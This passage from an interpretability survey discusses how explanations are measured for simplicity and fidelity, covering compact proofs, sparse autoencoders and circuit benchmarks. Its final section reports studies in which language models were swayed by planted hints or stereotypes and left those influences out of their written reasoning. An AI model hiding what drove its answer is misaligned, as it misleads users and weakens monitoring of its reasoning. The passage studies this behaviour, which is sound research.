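An explanation of unlimited size can meet any of these standards (average, percentile or worst case), because a complete copy of the model is right about every input. Researchers therefore describe a trade-off between fidelity and simplicity. This claim means little unless they specify how they measure simplicity, because different measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

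The table compares two possible explanations, "approve applicants who meet all five conditions" and "approve applicants who meet an odd number of three conditions". Each is written as rules that list which conditions an applicant must meet or fail.

| Measure | All of five | An odd number of three |
|---|---|---|
| Features named | 5 | 3 |
| Rules needed | 1 | 4 |
| Depth of the decision tree | 5 | 3 |
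| End points of the tree | 6 | 8 |

### Counting parts

Most measures of simplicity are counts like these. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 sources that propose ways to evaluate explanations, and 51 of them measure size. These sources count levels, nodes or end points for trees, and rules or the conditions in each rule for rule sets. For lists of importance scores, they usually count the features whose score is nonzero or above some threshold. LIME's complexity penalty can be such a count. Circuit researchers count components or connections, and people who train sparse autoencoders count active features.

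Counts are easy to compute, but they treat every item alike. Of the two explanations of an approval from earlier, one gives income an importance of 0.9 and credit history 0.1, and the other gives income and debt 0.5 each. Both name two features, though the first depends almost entirely on income. Some researchers instead use the entropy of the importance values, which is 0.47 bits for the first explanation and 1 bit for the second.

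A count also depends on the format. The loan model can be written as two rules with five conditions in total, a tree with four tests, or four weights and a threshold. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call counting "slippery" because it is often unclear what counts as one entity, and a very complex object and a very simple one both count as one. For example, even a circuit with only 5% of GPT-2 small's connections has about 1,600 of them, which is enough to involve every attention head and MLP layer in the model.

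### Limits on what people can take in

Researchers often base limits on the size of an explanation on the limits of human memory. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) cite the psychologist George Miller's 1956 argument that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. Koriche and colleagues' limit of four or five elements also comes from psychology.

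These numbers are a weak basis for a budget. An item can be a "chunk" of any size, so the limit depends on what the reader already knows. Lage and colleagues give the example of CIAFBINSA, which is nine items to someone who sees only letters and three to someone who recognises CIA, FBI and NSA. The limit is also on what people hold in memory, but someone reading written rules can scan for the one that applies and ignore the rest.

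Direct evidence about explanations is mixed. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) cites a study by Huysmans and colleagues which found that people spend longer on more complex rules. Lage and colleagues cite an experiment on house prices in which people found it harder to predict a model's output from longer explanations. But they also cite studies in which larger models were sometimes easier to interpret, and one in which more complete explanations helped people form an accurate picture of a recommendation system. They conclude that only experiments with machine-learning explanations can settle how sparse an explanation should be.

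### Description length

The description length of an explanation is the number of bits needed to send it to someone who knows the code. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, it assumes a particular code, so anyone can compute it.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply this idea to sparse autoencoders. Imagine sending a model's activity to a friend who already has the autoencoder's dictionary of features. For each active feature, the message must give its value and identify it. Picking one feature out of D takes log₂ D bits, so with L active features and B bits per value, the message needs at most about

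L · (B + log₂ D) bits.

Suppose each value takes 7 bits. Describing ten active features from a dictionary of 1,024 takes 10 · (7 + 10) = 170 bits. Describing six active features from a dictionary of 16,777,216 takes 6 · (7 + 24) = 186 bits, so the message is longer even though it lists fewer features.

Ayonrinde and colleagues compare three ways of describing GPT-2's activity. An autoencoder with 65 of its 25,000 features active needs 1,405 bits per token (a word or part of a word). The model's 768 raw activity values need 5,376 bits at the same precision. A dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one feature is ever active, needs 13,993 bits by their calculation, but they multiplied two terms that their formula adds. The formula gives about 2,006 bits, more than the autoencoder needs but less than the raw values. The comparison is also rough,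 because the autoencoder captures only 93% of the variation in the activity.

A better objection to the enormous dictionary is its own size, which these figures leave out because the sender transmits the dictionary only once. At 7 bits per number, the autoencoder's dictionary takes about 134 million bits, and its shorter messages save that many bits after about 34,000 tokens. A dictionary of every possible text would never save as many bits as it takes to send.

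Ayonrinde and colleagues compared autoencoders that reconstructed images of handwritten digits equally well. Those with many active features learned small fragments of digits, and those with very few learned what looked like whole digits from the dataset. The autoencoder with the shortest description length learned pen strokes that several digits share. This is encouraging, but the researchers judged the features by eye and did not test whether other people understood them better.

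Description length can also show when a more specialised feature is worth adding. Suppose one feature marks legal text and another marks French text, each is active 10% of the time, and they are independent. Adding a third feature for French legal text, which replaces the other two when both apply, lowers the average number of active features from 0.20 to 0.19. But the average number of bits needed to send which features are active, with each feature coded separately, rises from 0.938 to 0.954. If 8% of all texts were both legal and French, the third feature would reduce both the average number of active features and the number of bits, which would fall from 0.938 to 0.685.

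However, a short code is not necessarily easy to read. Compressing a text file, for example, reduces the number of bits but produces a string that people can't read.

### Surprise accounting

Bits can also measure an explanation's errors. Naming one of the 82 simple rules for the lender's four features takes 6.4 bits. The two-feature rule is wrong about one applicant, so to recover all the loan model's decisions from it, the lender must add the number of exceptions (4.1 bits for a number from 0 to 16) and identify that applicant (4 bits). The total is 14.4 bits, less than the 16 bits needed to list every decision. "Refuse everyone" has five exceptions, so its total is 22.5 bits.

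In this small example, listing the exception takes fewer bits than adding a second rule to cover it, which would take another 6.4 bits. But if the model had 16 more features that it ignored, there would be 65,536 exceptions. Listing them would take about 354,000 bits, while a second rule would take 32.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, proposes a similar sum in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024):

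total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The surprise of the explanation measures how many of its details could have turned out otherwise. The surprise of the behaviour given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour would still be by chance. Because both are in bits, researchers don't have to decide separately how much simplicity to give up for a gain in accuracy.

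ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight yes/no inputs. Its two halves use the same inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs. The table shows how the total falls as the explanation improves.

| What the explanation includes | Explanation (bits) | Remaining surprise (bits) | Total (bits) |
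|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each TRUE output is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is one bit per input. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so noticing that the final gate is an OR reduces the surprise to log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits per input. Specifying that gate takes one bit, because it could have been an AND.

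The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern across 15 pairs of matching positions. In the first layer, exactly one position in each pair has a NOT gate, while in later layers either both do or neither does. Noticing this takes 15 bits. It shows that the two halves tend to give opposite answers, which raises the chance of TRUE to 78.1%. The bits saved barely make up for the bits used. But wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate, and noticing this for all seven pairs takes only seven more bits. Together, these patterns make one half exactly the negation of the other, so joining them with OR always gives TRUE.

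ARC knows that no better explanation exists, except by chance, because its researchers built the circuit by choosing one half at random and negating it. Nobody has such knowledge about a trained network. A table of memorised facts can then count as a good enough explanation if no other explanation has a lower total. The explanation must also show why this particular circuit behaves as it does. "Always TRUE" would be a much shorter description of the outputs, but it would not show this.

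The number of bits needed for each part of an explanation depends on a reference class, meaning the set of circuits that might have occurred instead. The OR gate takes one bit if every gate is equally likely to be AND or OR. With four equally likely kinds of gate, the final gate and each of the seven pairs would take two bits, and the full explanation would take 31 bits instead of 23. The method's developers concede that their choice of reference class is somewhat arbitrary and that they have not resolved the problem.

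### Separating structure from interpretation

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a measure that separates what depends on the model from what depends on the reader. Their compositional description length is

(cost of the wiring + cost of the parts) + cost of interpreting the parts.

The bracketed terms measure structural complexity, which anyone can calculate after agreeing on a code. The last term measures how hard it is to relate each part to concepts the reader understands.

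They calculate the structural cost of a small classifier that identifies an animal and its colour from 64 input features, counting 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each box or wire in a diagram of the model. As a single block with 256 weights, the classifier has a structural cost of 2,096 bits. Splitting it into three blocks, including one for animal and one for colour that both use a shared intermediate result, lowers the total to 1,824 bits. Removing an unneeded wire from the shared result to the colour block lowers it to 1,744 bits and lets a reader study colour separately.

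Gauderis and colleagues regard the exact number of bits assigned to each box or wire as less important than the fact that the total falls. But whether the total falls also depends on those numbers. If each box or wire added more than about 75 bits, the single block would have the lowest total.

A simpler structure improves the explanation only if it reduces complexity by at least as much as it increases the difficulty of interpretation. Gauderis and colleagues argue that separating the colour block does not make the parts harder to interpret, but they have no general way to measure this difficulty. They suggest choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures people find easier to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. This suggestion relies on the hope that a successful model mostly exploits regularities that people can understand, though their theorems do not assume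 this. They also acknowledge that standard measures of complexity assume a reader with unlimited computing power, which is a poor model of a person.

### Whether simplicity depends on the reader

Their interpretation cost suggests that simplicity may depend on what the reader already knows, and so may not be a property of the explanation itself. Suppose loan officers already use the word "established" for applicants with a long credit history and a job. They can describe the loan model as "high income, and either low debt or established", but a newcomer also needs the definition of "established". Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow for this by defining description length relative to background knowledge, but they still consider how best to measure simplicity an open question.

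Lage and colleagues tested how definitions affect readers by giving them rules about which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or say whether a change in the inputs would affect it. New concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did, across all tasks and in both settings. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reports that extra lines also slowed people down much more than repetition. Its participants seemed to prefer one complicated line to several simpler lines that each defined a concept for the next. A definition that shortens an explanation can therefore make it harder to use, at least for readers who have to learn the concept.

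The best format also varies. Lage and colleagues cite one study in which people preferred decision trees to tables in games, and another in which they preferred tables for credit scoring and used them more accurately. *Visualizing Rule Sets* describes a third, in which structured text worked better than trees or tables when people had to identify specific conditions. Since all these formats can express the same decisions, an explanation's ease of use must depend on more than its content. Once a code is fixed, an explanation's length in bits can be calculated from the explanation alone, but a claim that people will find it simple needs to be tested with the intended readers and task.

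Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, tested whether larger formulas need more detailed explanations. They fitted formulas to five datasets and had a language model explain each one in words. A separate copy of the model then tried to reconstruct the formula from the explanation. If the reconstruction did not match the original closely enough on 200 test inputs, the first copy wrote a more detailed explanation, moving up a five-level scale from a general trend to a full account of every term.

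The process succeeded in 84% of 250 runs. Larger formulas tended to need more detail, but the correlation was 0.28, so size accounts for about 8% of the variation in detail. On one dataset, formulas with 12 to 17 parts succeeded in 62% of runs, while on another, formulas with 5 to 17 parts succeeded in 90%. On four of the five datasets, the level of detail varied more between repeated attempts to explain the same formula than between formulas.

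These results suggest that the explainer and the reader matter as well as the formula, but the range of sizes was narrow, and the only reader was a small language model. Mayrhuber and colleagues leave tests with human readers to future work. The levels also control the content only loosely. Many explanations succeeded at the second level, which requires only the terms and the direction of their effects. That would not normally be enough to recover a formula's coefficients, so the explanations probably contained more detail than their level required.

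## Measured trade-offs between fidelity and simplicity

Once researchers have chosen a measure of complexity, they can ask how much fidelity each addition to an explanation brings. The fidelity–simplicity frontier is the best fidelity attainable at each size. If size means the number of features, researchers can compute the loan model's frontier exactly. For each number of features, they try every rule that uses only that many and keep the one that agrees with the model on the most applicants.

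| Features used | Best choice | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (refuse everyone) | 68.75% |
| 1 | income | 81.25% |
| 2 | income, debt | 93.75% |
| 3 | income, debt and either other feature | 93.75% |
| 4 | all four | 100% |

Fidelity does not rise between two features and three because credit history and employment matter only in combination. Someone who added one feature at a time and stopped when fidelity stopped rising would never find the second route to approval. A flat step means that no single added feature helps, but adding several together still might. If size is measured in rules instead of features, the flat step disappears, and the best achievable fidelity rises from 68.75% with no rules to 93.75% with one and 100% with two.

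A fidelity score means little without the size of the explanation. A score of 93.75% is the best possible for a rule that uses two features but poor for one that uses all four. The rule "approve if income is high and credit history is long" scores 81.25%, the same as income alone, so there is no reason to prefer it. For a large network, nobody can try every explanation, so a published curve shows only the best ones that some method found, and higher fidelity may be possible at the same size.

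### From an explanation to a guarantee

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of trade-off with mathematical proofs. They reasoned that someone who understands a model should be able to prove that it performs well without running it on every input. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof, a higher guaranteed accuracy, or both.

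Suppose the loan model's decisions are always right, and a lender wants to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. The lender understands the roles of income and debt but knows nothing about the part that handles history and employment, so the lender has to assume the worst about that part. Whatever that part does, the model refuses applicants with a low income and approves those with a high income and low debt. For applicants with a high income and high debt, the decision depends on that part, so the lender has to count all four kinds of applicant in this group as errors. The proof checks four cases instead of 16 and guarantees an accuracy of at least 12/16, or 75%. Mean ablation gives a higher figure for the same explanation, 93.75%, but no guarantee.

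Gross and colleagues call this worst-case assumption pessimal ablation. They applied it to 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP layers, trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The transformers all work in much the same way: the attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so if the two largest numbers are 41 and 40, 41 gets about 77% of the attention. The order of the numbers has little effect.

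The brute-force proof runs a network on all 16,777,216 possible lists. It gives the exact accuracy but uses no understanding at all.

A shorter proof uses the network's structure. If the network is right about certain simpler lists with at most three different numbers, it must also be right about the mixed list they came from. For example, to cover the list 5, 9, 40, 12, the proof checks lists such as 5, 5, 40, 12 and 9, 9, 40, 12. It also assumes the least favourable order. The team calls this proof cubic because the work grows with the cube of how many different numbers are allowed.

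Sub-cubic proofs also use the attention pattern. A number far below the largest gets almost no attention, so these proofs group all such numbers together and assume that the list contains the most damaging one. The team tried 100 variants, for a total of 102 strategies. The table gives averages over the 151 networks. The last column gives an estimate of how many free parameters are still needed to describe the network's behaviour, given what the proof assumes about the network's structure.

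| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 0.953 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 0.349 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. The sub-cubic proof needs only 16 times fewer operations than the cubic proof and loses another 25 points.

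The averaging step in the last row doubles the guarantee with almost no extra computation. Suppose one part of a network adds 5 to the right answer's score when the largest number is odd and subtracts 5 when it is even. Another part does the opposite, to within 0.1. Together they can lower the score by at most 0.1. But a proof that takes each part's worst case separately allows for a loss of 10.1, because it treats the largest number as even for one part and odd for the other. The averaging step moves the second part's average effect into the first part before taking the worst cases, which brings the loss back to 0.1. It helps only if the prover knows which quantities a part barely depends on.

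### Tighter bounds at equal length

Some sub-cubic proofs replace the full table of attention scores with its strongest single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention regardless of the last number on the list. This pattern is on average about 620 times as strong as the next one, but the ratio varies between networks. A higher ratio means the simplified account is more faithful to that network. The same strategy gives proofs of equal length for every network, so Gross and colleagues could compare bounds at a fixed proof length. The bounds were tighter for networks where the account was more faithful.

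The ratio and the bound are loosely correlated. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the ratio accounts for 41% of the variation in the bound. An increase of one standard deviation (130) in the ratio goes with a rise of about 2.6 percentage points in the bound, measured as a share of the true accuracy.

The bound also measures only how often the network is right, which is narrower than faithfulness. An explanation that accounts for none of the network's mistakes can still support a nearly perfect guarantee. A low bound may result from worst-case assumptions in the proof, because when it isn't known how small errors in several parts combine, the proof has to allow for them adding up to a large one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who judged four interpretability methods by standards from the philosophy of science, still consider compact proofs promising because they take many of those standards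 into account.

### Compact proofs for other networks

The networks in the original study have no MLP layers, which are often the hardest part to explain. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied small transformers that add two numbers a and b and give the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had established what the MLP layer computes only by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that its neurons together approximate an integral:

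∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c)),

taken over φ from −π to π. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, k is one of a few frequencies the network uses, and c is a possible answer. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve, so the layer's error is the gap between the rectangles and the true area. The widths of the rectangles and the steepness of the curve put a limit on that gap, so the proof doesn't have to run the layer on all 3,481 pairs of numbers. The team's target was modest, a guaranteed error smaller than the quantity itself.

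Compact proofs can also help decide between rival explanations. Two research groups had proposed different accounts of how networks learn to combine permutations (reorderings of a set of items). In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proposed a third account that unifies them, and tested it on 100 networks trained on permutations of five items. For their proof, they built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. They then calculated how far its score for each right answer exceeds its scores for the wrong ones, and how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must also give the right answer.

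The new explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, in about a third of the time brute force takes. One of the older explanations guaranteed 0% for every network. The new explanation also guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks, but when the team inspected these, many turned out to work differently from the explanation. Excluding the networks that visibly deviated raised the average guarantee from 50.4% to 91.7%. Wu and colleagues treat a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation but a poor bound as only weak evidence against it, because the person who translated the explanation into a proof may have been needlessly pessimistic.

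All these proofs required people to work out each network by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to construct a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a replacement network that reconstructs several layers of a model from one shared set of features. In a test on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the resulting bounds are meaningful within a single MLP layer but guarantee nothing for the whole model.

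### Sparse features and lost performance

For most language models, then, researchers must rely on measured curves. With sparse autoencoders and transcoders, they usually plot the average number of active features against the damage done when the reconstruction replaces the model's own activity. A common measure of this damage is loss recovered, the percentage used in causal scrubbing, except that the baseline is the loss with the activity set to zero rather than with shuffled outputs. Each point on the curve comes from a replacement network trained with a different sparsity penalty. A new design is better if it recovers more loss with the same number of active features.

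As in causal scrubbing, a high percentage can hide considerable damage, here because zeroing a layer is so destructive. If zeroing a layer raises a model's loss from 3 to 10, a replacement network with a loss of 3.35 recovers 95% of the difference. But the extra 0.35 means that the model typically gives the right next word a probability about 30% lower than before. For the crosscoders in the story-writing model, the recovered share also varied by layer, falling from over 90% in the first to 13% in the last.

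A sparse description can also be worse at locating the concepts a model uses. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, used interchange interventions on multiple-choice science questions to test for two concepts in the language model Gemma 2 2B: the chosen answer and its position in the list. Interventions on selected raw activity values produced the predicted result 82% of the time for the answer and 63% for its position, averaged over layers. With sparse autoencoder features, the figures were 70% and 54%. Directions trained specifically for these concepts did best, at 88% and 76%. The comparison doesn't hold the number of selected features fixed, so it doesn't show the full trade-off between fidelity and simplicity, but it does show that a simpler description built from sparse features isn't automatically more faithful.

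### Circuit size and faithfulness

The same benchmark compares methods that search for circuits, and each method has to supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. The benchmark measures how much higher each circuit C rates the right answer than the answer that would be right for an altered prompt. It scales this difference to a faithfulness score f(C), which is 0 for the empty circuit and 1 for a circuit whose difference equals the full model's. Everything outside the circuit takes its activity from the altered prompt. Because Miller and colleagues had shown how much such choices affect the score, the benchmark fixes one altered prompt for each original.

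Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different goals, finding the parts that help a model do a task and finding all the parts that affect it. They therefore define two scores, both of which average over circuit sizes. With C_k for the circuit that contains a share k of the connections,

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1.

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task well. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is zero if every circuit behaves exactly like the model.

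On this scale, the best loan rules with 0 to 4 features score 0, 0.4, 0.8, 0.8 and 1. Joining these points with straight lines gives a CPR of 0.625 and a CMD of 0.375. A method that added the features in the worst order, with income last, would score 0 until it added income, because no rule without income beats "refuse everyone". Its CPR would be 0.125 and its CMD 0.875.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on this benchmark. The table gives CMD for random circuits, for the gradient-based methods EAP and EAP-IG, for a version of EAP that selects whole components instead of connections, and for a competition entry that discards connections whose estimated effect changes sign between samples of the data. All columns except the first are for Llama 3.1 8B.

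| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names | Arithmetic | Questions about colours | Easy science | Hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Whole components | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Competition entry | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – | – |

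Circuits of connections come close to the model on name completion and arithmetic, but less close on science questions. The competition entry gained little on the tasks that were already nearly solved and did much worse on questions about colours. Whole components score poorly partly because the measure of size counts each included component as including all its outgoing connections.

CMD also gives little weight to circuits small enough to read. All the circuits with less than 1% of the connections together contribute 1% of the area, while those with more than half contribute 50%. A method whose circuits fail completely up to 5% of the connections and match the model from 10% onwards would have a CMD of about 0.07, which looks excellent, even though none of its small circuits work. In GPT-2 small, 5% of the connections is about 1,600, so any circuit that did work would be too large for a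 person to understand.

Like other circuit scores, CPR can exceed 1. For name completion in Gemma 2, EAP-IG reached a CPR of 3.20, so on average its circuits favored the right name about three times as strongly as the full model did. Its CMD on the same task was 0.04. CMD is never smaller than the gap between CPR and 1, so the two scores must come from different selections of connections, one giving the best task performance and the other the closest match to the full model.

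*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) raises an objection to CMD as well. The metric penalizes a method for correctly identifying parts of the model that work against the right answer, because including those parts in its small circuits lowers f.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to use a known circuit for name completion, to check whether each method ranks the true connections above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing about 0.5. EAP scored 0.78 with mean ablation and 0.73 with altered prompts, although on GPT-2 small it had a much better CMD with altered prompts (0.03 compared with 0.29). These are different models, so the reversal is only a hint that a method with a better CMD may not be better at finding the true connections.

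### Models trained with sparse weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, researchers at OpenAI trained models in which small circuits are more likely to exist, instead of searching for a small circuit in an ordinary model. They set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

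The team trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicts code equally well overall, and this ratio stayed roughly the same at higher and lower target losses.

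Some of these circuits are small enough to describe completely. The one for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

Another circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text to determine whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The researchers predicted from this that a long list would dilute the signal and cause the model to treat a nested list as unnested. The full model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about inputs outside the original test is better evidence for an explanation than a small circuit alone.

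At a fixed model size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and the team has not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The trade-off for simpler circuits is therefore in computing power and ability rather than fidelity.

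A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models are individually meaningful, far more than in an ordinary model.

To explain an existing model, the OpenAI team trained a sparse model alongside it, with learned maps that translate activity between the two. Changing the sparse model's record of the quotation mark made the existing model much more likely to produce the other kind. This result is preliminary, and the sparse model, like a replacement network, may not match the existing one everywhere.

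### Is the trade-off a law?

The trade-off between fidelity and simplicity is partly true by definition, since allowing larger explanations never lowers the best achievable fidelity. But this doesn't determine how much fidelity a small explanation loses, and researchers can improve on a measured trade-off curve in several ways.

One is to search better. The rule based on income and credit history is below the loan model's frontier, because replacing credit history with debt raises its fidelity by 12.5 points without adding a feature. Similarly, Ladner and Althoff retrained GPT-2's sparse autoencoder and got a much lower certified error with far fewer active features. The original autoencoder cannot have been on the frontier for that error measure, since its training never accounted for altered inputs.

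*Interactions between crosscoder features* shows that crosscoders can be simplified up to a point with almost no loss of fidelity. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature at each neuron supplies on average 30% of the total strength of the features acting on it. Adding a penalty for interactions between features raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, but raising the share to 92% increased the error by 25%. In the middle layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance that a moderately penalised crosscoder recovers, compared with 10% for an ordinary one. The trade-off curves had a similar shape in another family of language models whose sizes span three orders of magnitude, which suggests that the pattern is not specific to one small model.

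Another way is to change the vocabulary. If the loan officers' term "established" (a long history and a job) counts as one feature, the loan model's frontier reaches 100% with three features and the flat step disappears, even though the model itself has not changed.

Another option is to change the model. If the lender abolished the second route to approval, the two-feature rule would be exact, but the lender would refuse one kind of applicant who used to get a loan. Training with sparse weights is a less drastic change. When the OpenAI team made their sparse models larger but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the models predicted code better and their circuits became smaller.

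These results show that much of the measured trade-off is due to current methods and models, but the evidence comes from small models and simple tasks. The OpenAI researchers acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. In that case, better searches would get closer to the frontier, but short explanations would still be inaccurate.

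## Whether a good average vouches for a single explanation

Suppose a lender tests an explanation method on 1,000 past decisions and finds that it explains 950 of them correctly. The lender then uses the method to explain a refusal to an applicant. Defenders of averages say the applicant can be 95% sure that this explanation is correct. Critics answer that 95% is the method's average accuracy across many decisions, and that this explanation may be much less reliable.

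The defenders are right if the applicant's case is drawn at random from cases like those in the test. But people tend to ask about decisions that surprise them. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants ask, and 40 of the method's 50 errors are in their cases. The method is then right for 60% of the people who ask and 98.9% of those who don't.

The earlier limit for a change in the distribution of inputs applies here too. With an overall error rate of 5%, the error rate among the cases people ask about can be as high as 50% if they ask about one case in 10, and 100% if they ask about one in 20.

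A method can even score 95% while getting every important case wrong. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a score based on editing the input. An explanation fails only if the edit changes the model's answer and the explanation doesn't mention the edit. If 5% of edits change the answer, explanations that never mention any edit score 95%. The paper therefore also reports how often explanations mention the edits that did change the answer, which is 0% in this example.

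### Hints that models don't mention

Much of the evidence comes from chain of thought, the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. Researchers score it as a rate over many questions, but users read it one answer at a time, often as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers that use chain of thought treat it as a way to make models interpretable. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 out of 27 did.

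*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) gave an early warning that a model's explanation can hide social bias. In one of its tasks, described in *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness et al., 2025), each question asks a model to choose between two people, for example to say which is incompetent, without enough information to decide. Turpin and colleagues added weak evidence about what each person was doing, and found that some explanations used it to justify choices based on stereotypes.

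Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 runs, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. The explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender. Someone who read just one of them could not have noticed the omission.

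Later tests plant a hint in the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. If the hint changes the model's answer, researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, models disclosed that they had used hints in only 1% to 20% of cases, according to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026). The same paper reports much higher figures from *Lie to Me* (2026), which tested 12 models with publicly available weights and found faithfulness scores from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted a model's score better than size did.

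The rate also depends on which text the user sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 such models. The model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4% of cases, only in its final answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. A user who reads the reasoning would therefore see the hint acknowledged in about 88% of cases, compared with about 33% for one who sees only the answer.

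Models may be least likely to disclose the influences that matter most. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted text into a model's reasoning, such as a resolution to avoid a particular answer, and then asked the model about its changed response. Models sometimes disclosed plausible reasons but almost never extreme ones. Even Qwen3-235B, which disclosed more than most, mentioned extreme reasons only 17.9% of the time. If errors cluster in this way, an average over all influences overstates how far a user can rely on the explanation of a troubling answer.

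However, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. This is most plausible when the hint made no difference. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading hint in 67% to 76% of cases. Earlier work counted all such cases as faithful, but this paper treats a failure to mention the hint as hidden unfaithfulness. Because these cases are so common, how they are counted can change the average substantially.

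### Reasoning that the task requires

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suspected that models don't mention many hints because they can use them without writing anything down. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR gave three models maths problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, together with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers instead of multiple-choice options, which made guessing impractical, so a correct answer showed that the model had used the clue.

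The 131 clues ranged from plain statements to puzzles hidden in emails. For each clue, METR measured how well the model could work out the answer without written reasoning. The three clues the team copied from an earlier Anthropic test were trivial for every model.

In 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is relaxed because reasoning that shows the main steps passes even if it misstates where the problem came from. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", a model passes if it claims to have seen the sum in a dream and then works it out correctly. On a strict standard, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, models were unreliable even with complex clues.

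METR's result gives users a condition they can check for a single answer. If the model cannot solve the task without written reasoning, the main steps are probably in the text. But METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and it acknowledges that the prompt may have made them mention the clues more often.

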